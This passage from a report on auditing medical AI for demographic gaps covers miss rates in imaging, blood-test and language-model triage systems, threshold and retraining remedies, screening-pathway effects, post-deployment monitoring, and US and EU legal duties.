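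Chen and colleagues also retrained MedNeXt with computer-generated tumours added to real scans. In the eastern collection, its miss rate fell to 5% in both Black and White patients, but its false positive rate rose from under 1% to about 10%. Much of the improvement could therefore come from a greater tendency to label scans positive. A fair comparison would hold the false positive rate fixed.

### Liver disease from blood tests

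The same questions arise when the input is numerical data. Straw and Wu (*Investigating for bias in healthcare algorithms*, 2022) rebuilt published models that predict liver disease from the Indian Liver Patient Dataset, which contains blood test results for 441 men and 142 women. Earlier papers had reported the models' accuracy without separating results by sex.

Straw and Wu trained four common types of model 100 times each and calculated the miss rate for each sex. All four missed a larger share of sick women than of sick men. The gap was 21 percentage points for random forests and 24 for logistic regression, the two types that earlier papers had rated most effective.

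The dataset includes 324 men and 92 women with liver disease. If a 24-point gap in miss rates applied to all 92 women, about 22 more of them would go undiagnosed than at the men's rate. An overall accuracy figure can easily hide this because three quarters of the patients are men.

Repeating the training 100 times shows that the result doesn't depend on one lucky split of the data. But every repetition reuses the same 92 women, so the sample is no larger, and women's miss rate has a margin of error of up to 10 points either way. That margin doesn't easily explain a gap of 24 points. These results don't show whether the gap would appear in another hospital, but a developer could test that cheaply, since the models need only routine blood tests and little computing power.

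### Language models that rate Black patients as more urgent

In triage, a missed case is an urgent patient whom the system rates as able to wait. Most of the gaps described so far put a disadvantaged group at greater risk of a miss, but Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Disparity Laundering*, found the opposite in language models.

Wang and colleagues took 120 real emergency cases from a Boston hospital and wrote versions of each that differed only in the patient's stated race. Teams of five copies of the same language model then discussed each version and agreed on a triage level, from 1 (most urgent) to 5. They tested five families of models and four ways of organising the discussion, and ran each combination three times.

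The Black version was rated more urgent on average than the White version in 57 of the 60 runs, and there was no difference in the other three. All 60 runs used the same 120 cases, so they are not independent, but the direction was consistent across models.

The effect was small, with an average gap over the three runs of between 0.02 and 0.07 of a triage level in each combination. A gap of 0.05 would result if the Black version were rated one level more urgent in one case out of 20 and the same in the rest. When the models answered before any discussion, changing the race altered the level in 6% to 11% of readings, depending on the model. Across all five models, about four in five of those changes made the Black version more urgent. The models' ordinary errors were far larger than the effect of race, since their answers differed from the hospital's recorded level by 0.7 to 1.0 levels on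 average.

The models were about equally accurate on the Black and White versions of the 60 cases with a recorded urgency level, so accuracy did not reveal the bias. Rating a case as more urgent can make the rating more accurate if the model was underestimating the urgency and less accurate if it wasn't, so the gains and losses can cancel out. An auditor can find this kind of bias by running the complete system on the same patient with only the group changed and comparing the final decisions.

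Checking a single stage isn't enough. Wang and colleagues removed every mention of race from the information used for the final decision, and the gap hardly changed. By then, the individual models had already assigned slightly different triage levels and test orders based on the race label.

More urgent care for Black patients can do harm, even though it may look like a correction for past neglect. An emergency department can see only so many people at once, so moving one patient up the queue delays another. Unneeded tests and admissions also have risks and costs for the patients who get them.

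The study doesn't report miss rates, meaning how often the models classified truly urgent patients of either race as able to wait. Changing one word also doesn't reproduce the differences between real patients' records. A pulse oximeter may overestimate blood oxygen in a patient with dark skin, or a nurse may record the same pain as less severe. A model that rates patients as more urgent when their records include the word "Black" could still under-triage Black patients if the rest of the record makes them look healthier than they are. An audit therefore needs both the word-swap test and a comparison of miss rates in real patients.

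### How the fields compare

The table covers the systems in this section. A rating for strength of evidence refers only to the gap in that row.

| Field | Direction of the gap | Size | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin photographs | More cancers missed on dark skin | 28 and 46 points in two models | Moderate. Biopsy results and matched cases, but only 48 or 49 cancers per group, one hospital and older models |
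| DermaSensor | More cancers missed on darker skin | 4 points | Weak. Company figures without cancer counts |
| Diabetic eye screening | Unclear | Unclear | Weak. Too few sick people per group, and unreadable images could add to any gap |
| Pathology slides | Worse ranking for Black patients | AUROC lower by 3 to 16 points | Moderate for ranking. No miss rates for cancer |
| Pancreatic CT, by race | Differs between collections | Unclear | Very weak. Two tumour scans from Black patients in one collection and 20 in another |
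| Pancreatic CT, by age | More tumours missed in younger adults | 28 points in the best model | Fairly strong. Same direction in all 12 models, but one collection |
| Liver disease from blood tests | More women missed | 21 and 24 points in two types of model | Moderate. All four types agree, but one dataset with 92 sick women |
| Language models in triage | Black version rated more urgent | 0.02 to 0.07 of a triage level | Strong for the effect of the race label in these 120 cases. No miss rates |

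## Reducing a gap and keeping it small in use

A remedy has to fit the cause of the gap. Petersen and colleagues match several causes of unequal performance with possible remedies. The table adapts their list and adds thresholds and workflow.

| What the audit found | Remedy | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| A group's scores run low, but the software ranks its members well | A separate threshold, preferably by machine or image view | More false alarms in that group |
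| A flexible model saw too few examples from the group | More images, or a simpler model | Collecting and labelling images |
| The model is too simple to fit both groups | A larger model | Retraining and retesting |
| The same appearance means different things in different groups | Separate models, or extra inputs such as age | Fewer training images per model |
| The images don't contain enough information | A different scan or an additional test | Equipment and clinic time |
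| The recorded diagnoses are wrong more often in one group | New labels from biopsy or follow-up | Expert time |
| Readers overrule correct flags, or patients never reach follow-up | Changes to the workflow | Staff time |

Petersen and colleagues do not guarantee that these remedies will work, partly because methods for identifying the cause of a gap are still poor. If two causes are plausible, it makes sense to try the cheaper remedy first.

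### Moving the threshold

The easiest remedy is usually to change the threshold. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* recommends checking thresholds before retraining, and its reanalysis of nine published studies supports that order. Of 49 gaps between groups in sensitivity or false positive rate, 36 were statistically significant, compared with at most 1 of 34 gaps in AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients and does not depend on the threshold. Some real gaps in ranking may have gone undetected, and the researchers did not test any threshold method.

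The standard procedure comes from *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. It leaves the model unchanged and needs only each patient's score, group and true diagnosis.

1. Take patients with confirmed diagnoses who played no part in training, and sort the sick ones by group.
2. Pick a target miss rate. In each group, set the threshold so that this share of the sick people score below it. With 100 sick people and a target of 20%, the threshold is the 21st lowest score.
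3. Calculate the false positive rate that each threshold produces among the group's healthy members.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for other targets. Give each miss and each false alarm a cost, and keep the target with the lowest total.
5. Measure both error rates again on new patients.

Hardt, Price and Srebro assume so much data that chance hardly matters, so the last step is an addition to their method.

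Equalizing miss rates requires only one fixed threshold per group. Equalized odds, which also requires equal false positive rates, can be much harder to reach. Each threshold gives a group one point on its ROC curve, and two groups have the same pair of error rates only where their curves meet. If they don't meet at a useful point, equalizing both rates requires calling some people back at random.

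At a threshold of 1, groups A and C from the section on causes both have a false positive rate of 16%, but the software misses 16% of the sick people in group A and 31% in group C. No threshold gives group C the same two rates as group A. The programme could instead match group C's rates by calling back everyone in group A who scores above 1.6, plus a random 11% of those who score lower. Group A's false positive rate would stay at 16%, but its miss rate would rise to 31%, and nobody in group C would benefit. This would equalise the rates by levelling down, which a screening service would have a hard time defending to patients.

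### Objections to thresholds by race

A threshold based on a few cases is unreliable. If a group has 20 sick people and the target miss rate is 20%, the threshold is the fifth lowest score among them. The true miss rate at that threshold could easily be as low as 9% or as high as 44%. With 500 sick people, the range narrows to about 17% to 24%. A programme can reduce the risk of a large error by moving a small group's threshold only part of the way from the shared one, and moving it further as cases accumulate.

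Hospitals also have to know who belongs to the group. In the comparison cited in the first section, health records correctly identified only 71% of patients who described themselves as Black. In the earlier example, a lower threshold cuts group B's miss rate from 31% to 16%. If group B's records were equally incomplete, the 29% of members recorded under another label would keep the old threshold and its 31% miss rate, so the group's overall rate would fall to 20% instead of 16%.

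A deeper objection to separate thresholds is that two patients with the same score get different decisions because of their race. Whether that is unfair depends on the risk the score represents in each group. Suppose that, among people with a certain score, 3% of group A and 6% of group B have the disease. A shared threshold then requires group B's members to be at higher risk before they are called back, and a lower threshold for them corrects the error. If the figure is 3% in both groups, separate thresholds treat people at equal risk differently, which Corbett-Davies and Goel object to. An auditor can compare the two figures using the records, although underdiagnosis in group B could make them look equal when they are not.

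### Thresholds by site, machine or view

A programme can avoid much of this difficulty by setting thresholds according to how the image was made, as Lotter did with chest X-ray views. In the NHS study, Kelly and colleagues used older mammograms from each screening service to choose a threshold for that service, leaving the model unchanged. They aimed for the highest sensitivity the service could handle.

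The machine can affect the software's results as much as the site can. Among women imaged on Hologic equipment, the software recalled 10.9% of those scanned on a newer model and 6.3% of those scanned on an older one. If the newer machine raises scores for women with and without cancer, a shared threshold will miss more cancers on the older machine, and any group that mostly uses older machines will have a higher miss rate. Setting a separate threshold for each machine would fix that without any data on ethnicity. But if the women scanned on the newer machine had more cancer, a higher threshold for that machine would miss more of their cancers. The service can't tell from recall rates which explanation is right, so it needs to compare the scores of confirmed cancers from both machines.

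Such thresholds remove only the part of a gap that the equipment explains. Most of the chest X-ray models described earlier still had racial gaps in false alarms among images from a single hospital and a single view.

### Changing how the model learns

Retraining is worth the effort mainly when the software ranks patients in one group poorly. The simplest approach is to balance the data so that the model sees each group equally often during training. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers*, Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues (2022) compared nine methods on the Boston and Stanford collections and found that none beat simple balancing for the worst-served group, including some designed to help that group. One of these, GroupDRO, gives more weight to whichever group currently has the largest error. Another, Just Train Twice, trains a model and then trains a second one with extra weight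 on the images that the first got wrong.

Other methods add a penalty during training when the groups' scores differ. With a large enough penalty, the models reached equal sensitivity and specificity, but their ranking and calibration worsened for every group. Zhang, Dullerud and colleagues also cite a check of Boston images in which the automatic "no finding" labels had an F1 score of only 0.54. Some of the gaps these methods were meant to close may therefore have come from labelling errors.

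Researchers report better results with newer methods. Kurian, Caquilpan Parra and colleagues (2026), in *Worst-Group Equalized Odds Regularization for Multi-Attribute Fair Medical Image Classification*, describe a method that finds, in each batch of training images, the group whose sick members have the lowest average score and the group whose healthy members have the highest. To make the model rank the hardest cases better, the method penalises it when the lowest-scoring sick people in the first group score below healthy people, or when the highest-scoring healthy people in the second group score above sick people.

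On a set of 3,300 eye scans for glaucoma, a combined measure of the gaps in sensitivity and false positive rate (0 means equality) fell from 0.354 to 0.226, while AUROC fell by only 0.006. On chest X-rays, the same measure for race fell from 0.316 to 0.174. GroupDRO and Just Train Twice also narrowed the gaps, but by less.

These results don't overturn the 2022 finding, because the comparison left out plain balancing. It did include FairBatch, which adjusts the mix of each batch during training, but FairBatch did worse than the new method. The chest X-rays also came only from patients with at least one of three diseases, so the test included nobody with a clear X-ray. Because the measure combines two error rates, it doesn't show how many more sick people the new method would find.

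### CMAC-MMD and combined groups

Methods that treat race and sex separately can overlook gaps between groups defined by both. Suppose software misses 20% of cases in Black women and White men, and 10% in Black men and White women, with equal numbers of sick people in each of the four groups. The miss rate is then 15% for each race and each sex, so a method that checks only those averages would not detect the gap. Intersectional methods compare the combined groups, such as Black women and White women.

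One of these is CMAC-MMD, which Zhang, Dunn and colleagues (2025) developed in *Intersectional Fairness in Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Disease Classification* for models that match images with text. For each training image, the method measures how much better the image matches the text for the correct diagnosis than the closest text for a wrong one. This margin shows how certain the model is. The method then penalises differences between groups in the whole distribution of margins, so that sick members of one group don't end up clustered near the borderline. It uses patients' demographic data only during training.

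The paper's main results are for the largest gap in sensitivity between any two combined groups. The paper also lists how many sick people each model missed in each group, and the gaps calculated from those counts are different.

| Largest gap in sensitivity, in percentage points | Ordinary training | CMAC-MMD |
|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, as published | 50 | 26 |
| Skin lesions, from the counts | 28 | 20 |
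| Glaucoma, as published | 41 | 31 |
| Glaucoma, from the counts | 30 | 32 |

The published gaps may be averages over three training runs, and the counts may come from only one. Even so, the counts suggest a much smaller improvement for skin lesions than the published gaps do, and they show none for glaucoma.

Chance could explain much of this, because two of the skin groups had only 13 and 8 cancers. In the smaller group, finding one more cancer raises sensitivity by 12.5 percentage points. Those groups also combined age and sex, so the results are not evidence about skin colour.

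CMAC-MMD found more disease overall. It reduced missed skin cancers from 64 to 46 out of 379, and missed glaucoma cases from 549 to 521 out of 721. It still missed 72% of the glaucoma cases, far too many for screening. Simply reweighting the training data did nearly as well on skin lesions, with the same AUROC and a published gap of 28 points.

The same tests show that a fairness method can widen gaps between groups. When FairCLIP, an earlier method, corrected for age, sex and race one after another in the glaucoma data, the largest gap between combined groups grew from 41 to 66 points, and AUROC fell from 0.71 to 0.67.

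### Whether the gains last

*The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* found that models corrected to be fair on their original data were not consistently fair on new datasets. In CMAC-MMD's one outside test, on about 12,000 skin images from another collection, the largest gap was 15 points, compared with 23 for ordinary training. But the CMAC-MMD model transferred poorly, with its AUROC falling from 0.97 to 0.76. A hospital can't assume that a vendor's fairness results will hold for its own patients.

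A method can also improve one measure of fairness while making another worse. In *Detecting and Mitigating AI Bias in Health Care*, Mateedulsatit and Srisa-An (2026) reweighted data for a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital, and added information about missing data. The racial gap in the share of positive predictions narrowed from 0.206 to 0.124, but the equalized odds ratio, where 1 means equal error rates, fell from 0.444 to 0.291. In a second dataset, even the gap in positive predictions grew slightly. Although this model predicts readmission rather than screening for disease, Ionescu and colleagues found in simulations that reweighting can do similar damage in a screening model.

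Another approach gives the model demographic information instead of trying to hide it. Xu, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Patient-Conditioned Adaptive Offsets for Reliable Diagnosis across Subgroups*, keep a trained model fixed and add a small network that adjusts some of its layers according to details such as the patient's age and sex. Dermatologists similarly judge a mole on a child differently from one on a pensioner. On one skin dataset, sensitivity was 4.1% higher than with the best competing method, and Xu and colleagues report larger gains for under-represented patients. But the dataset has only 2,298 images, and Zhang, Dunn and colleagues had rejected it as too small for comparing groups.

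Hiding demographic information made little difference in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*. The median racial gap in false alarms was 9.2 points when the researchers removed demographic terms from the reports used in the first stage of training, and 10.2 points when they added a sentence stating each patient's race, sex and age band.

### The clinician and the software together

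Patients are affected by the errors of the whole screening pathway, and its miss rate can differ greatly from the software's. Suppose a human reader and the software each miss 20% of cancers, and the service recalls every woman whom either of them flags. The service then misses 4% of cancers if their misses are unrelated, and 20% if they always miss the same cancers. If it recalls only women whom both flag, it misses 36% when their misses are unrelated and 20% when they are the same.

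The reader and the software may miss many of the same cancers, and the amount of overlap can differ between groups. If dense tissue hides the same tumours from both, a second opinion adds little for women with dense breasts. Software that has equal miss rates across groups when used alone could then leave a gap when a service combines it with a reader.

Readers also change their decisions when they see the software's output. Someone who trusts it may look less carefully at an image it has cleared, and someone who has seen many false alarms may dismiss a correct flag. The effect can vary by group. Zhang, Dunn and colleagues cite a study in which AI assistance widened the gap between primary care doctors' accuracy on light skin and on dark skin by five percentage points.

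A net gain in cancers found can hide losses for some patients. When Kelly and colleagues simulated replacing the second human reader with software, this arrangement found 231 cancers that two humans had missed, but it also missed 40 that they had found. An auditor should find out which demographic groups the women with those 40 missed cancers belonged to.

### A second look at cleared images

One way to use software without removing any human check is to have it flag images that the readers have already cleared, for someone to review again. The Scottish service described in the first section did this, and needed about 122 reviews for each extra cancer. The pathway's miss rate is then

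readers' miss rate × (1 − share of their misses that the software flags × share of those that the reviewer recalls)

This kind of review can help every group and still widen the gap, as in this invented example:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers the readers miss | 20% | 30% |
| Share of those the software flags | 50% | 40% |
| Share of flagged cancers the reviewer recalls | 60% | 40% |
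| **Miss rate after review** | **14.0%** | **25.2%** |

The gap grows from 10 points to about 11. An audit needs all three rates for each group. If the software flags fewer of group B's missed cancers, the service can lower the threshold for review, which adds reading time but doesn't directly cause healthy women to be called back. If reviewers dismiss more of group B's correct flags, a lower threshold will help less, and the service should look at how the reviewers decide.

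### Getting every positive patient to a diagnosis

Better follow-up can close a gap that the software did not cause. In the earlier example of losses along the pathway, the software finds 85% of cases in both groups, but follow-up reaches 95% of patients who test positive in group A and 85% in group B. As a result, among sick people who attend screening, 19% in group A and 28% in group B go undiagnosed.

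Raising group B's follow-up to 95% would remove that difference. To get the same result by changing the threshold, the programme would have to cut the software's miss rate in group B from 15% to 5%, which would cause many more false alarms. It would also send more patients into a follow-up system that already loses too many of them.

Guaranteeing follow-up means the service books the appointment itself and assigns a named person to contact anyone who misses it. The same person should handle images that the software can't read. In the NHS study, women whose images the software couldn't process still needed a second human reader, so a service can't eliminate second readers entirely.

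### The NHS threshold change

Kelly and colleagues tested the software silently alongside live screening in London. After about two weeks, it was recalling far more women than expected because the first thresholds were too low, so they raised them.

| Recall rate | Service 1 | Service 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Software, first threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
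| Software, new threshold | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

The target was to keep the software's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. The first service barely met that target, and at the second the software's rate was still more than 5 points above the reader's. The older data came from around 2016, and the live test ran in 2023 and 2024. In between, the services had introduced new machines and the readers had become more selective. The mix of patients also differed. Kelly and colleagues expect new thresholds to be enough for moderate changes like these, but think large changes in imaging may require retraining.

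In a programme where the software influences care, raising a threshold would create more misses, and not necessarily the same number in each group. Groups A and B from the section on causes show the effect:

| Shared threshold | Miss rate, group A | Miss rate, group B | Gap, in points | FPR, group A | FPR, group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7% | 16% | 9 | 31% | 16% |
| 1.0 | 16% | 31% | 15 | 16% | 7% |
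| 1.5 | 31% | 50% | 19 | 7% | 2% |

Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 adds 9 misses per 100 sick people in group A and 15 in group B. The main benefit, fewer false alarms, goes mostly to group A. A manager who saw only the overall recall rate would think the change had gone well.

If new machines have raised everyone's scores, a higher threshold may simply return miss rates to their old levels. The London test included only 73 cancers, too few to show whether this was true for any group. In their older data, Kelly and colleagues found that the software somewhat overestimated risk for Asian women and women in their fifties, mostly above the range of thresholds they used. A service that later raises its threshold above that range could create a difference between groups that did not appear in its original audit.

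Before changing the threshold, a service can estimate the effect by applying the old and new thresholds to stored scores for confirmed cancers and counting how many cancers each threshold would miss in every group. The scores should come from images taken on the machines now in use, since scores from older machines may have made the first threshold wrong.

### What to track while misses are hidden

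The true miss rate takes years to measure, so Kelly and colleagues used the recall rate as an early substitute. The recall rate is useful for detecting excess false alarms but poor at detecting missed cancers. If 8 women in 1,000 have cancer and the software's sensitivity falls from 90% to 70%, the recall rate drops by only 0.16 percentage points, which is much too small to notice among normal weekly changes.

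A service should therefore track several measures for each group:

| Available after | Measure | What a change may indicate |
|---|---|---|
| Days | Unreadable images, and the spread of scores | New equipment or settings |
| Weeks | Recall rate, and share of software flags that readers overrule | A shifted threshold, or readers losing trust |
| One to three months | Share of cancers found by human readers that the software also flagged | Falling sensitivity |
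| One to three months | Share of positive patients who completed follow-up | Patients lost after screening |
| One to three years | Interval cancers, and stage at diagnosis | A change in the true miss rate |

The best early sign of missed disease is the share of cancers found by human readers that the software also flagged. This measure works only if someone reads the images without seeing the software's result, and it leaves out cancers that both the reader and the software missed. If the software clears images that no human sees, the service has to send a random sample of them to a reader.

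Gaps take longer to measure in small groups. Suppose a service screens 40,000 women a year and 5% of them belong to one ethnic group. At the rate in the NHS study, screening would find about 15 cancers a year in that group, so it would take ten years to reach the 150 that Kelly and colleagues consider a minimum. Recall rates can be measured more precisely, but with 500 women from the group screened each quarter, the quarterly rate would still have a margin of error of about 2 percentage points. Kelly and colleagues suggest using several fairness measures over rolling periods of different lengths, with central oversight. Pooling results nationally would help most.

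The plan should also include a response for when a measure crosses its limit. Restoring a second human reader for all images is a reasonable first step, because it protects patients while someone looks for the cause. Lowering the threshold immediately could make matters worse if the cause is a broken machine.

### Legal and reporting duties

The US health department issued a rule in May 2024 under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bans discrimination by health providers that receive federal money. The rule covers "patient care decision support tools", including AI. It requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from using them. Providers had until May 2025 to comply.

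Most image-reading software takes only the image as input, so those two duties, read literally, may not apply to it, although the general ban on discrimination does. Varying the threshold by race would make race an input, but varying it by machine would not. The rule does not set a maximum gap in miss rates. Agencies can revise or withdraw such rules, so an audit should cite the version in force when the audit is done.

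The FDA's draft guidance on subgroup testing, mentioned in the section on measurement, isn't binding. The agency also lets a manufacturer get advance approval for specified future changes to a device through a predetermined change control plan. Kelly and colleagues think these plans can help keep AI safe as conditions change. An auditor should check whether the plan requires the manufacturer to measure each group's miss rate before and after an update.

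The European Union's AI Act treats most AI in medical devices as high-risk. Developers must check their data for bias, and the instructions must give performance for specific groups where appropriate. The Act also allows developers to process sensitive data such as ethnicity, with safeguards, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. As adopted, the Act applies these duties to medical devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by a year.

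Reporting guidelines for medical AI now call for results by patient subgroup, as *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* notes. A table of AUROCs by group can meet these guidelines. A hospital can go further by asking in its purchase contract for the number of sick people found and missed in each group at the threshold it will use, access to the raw scores, and notice before any update.
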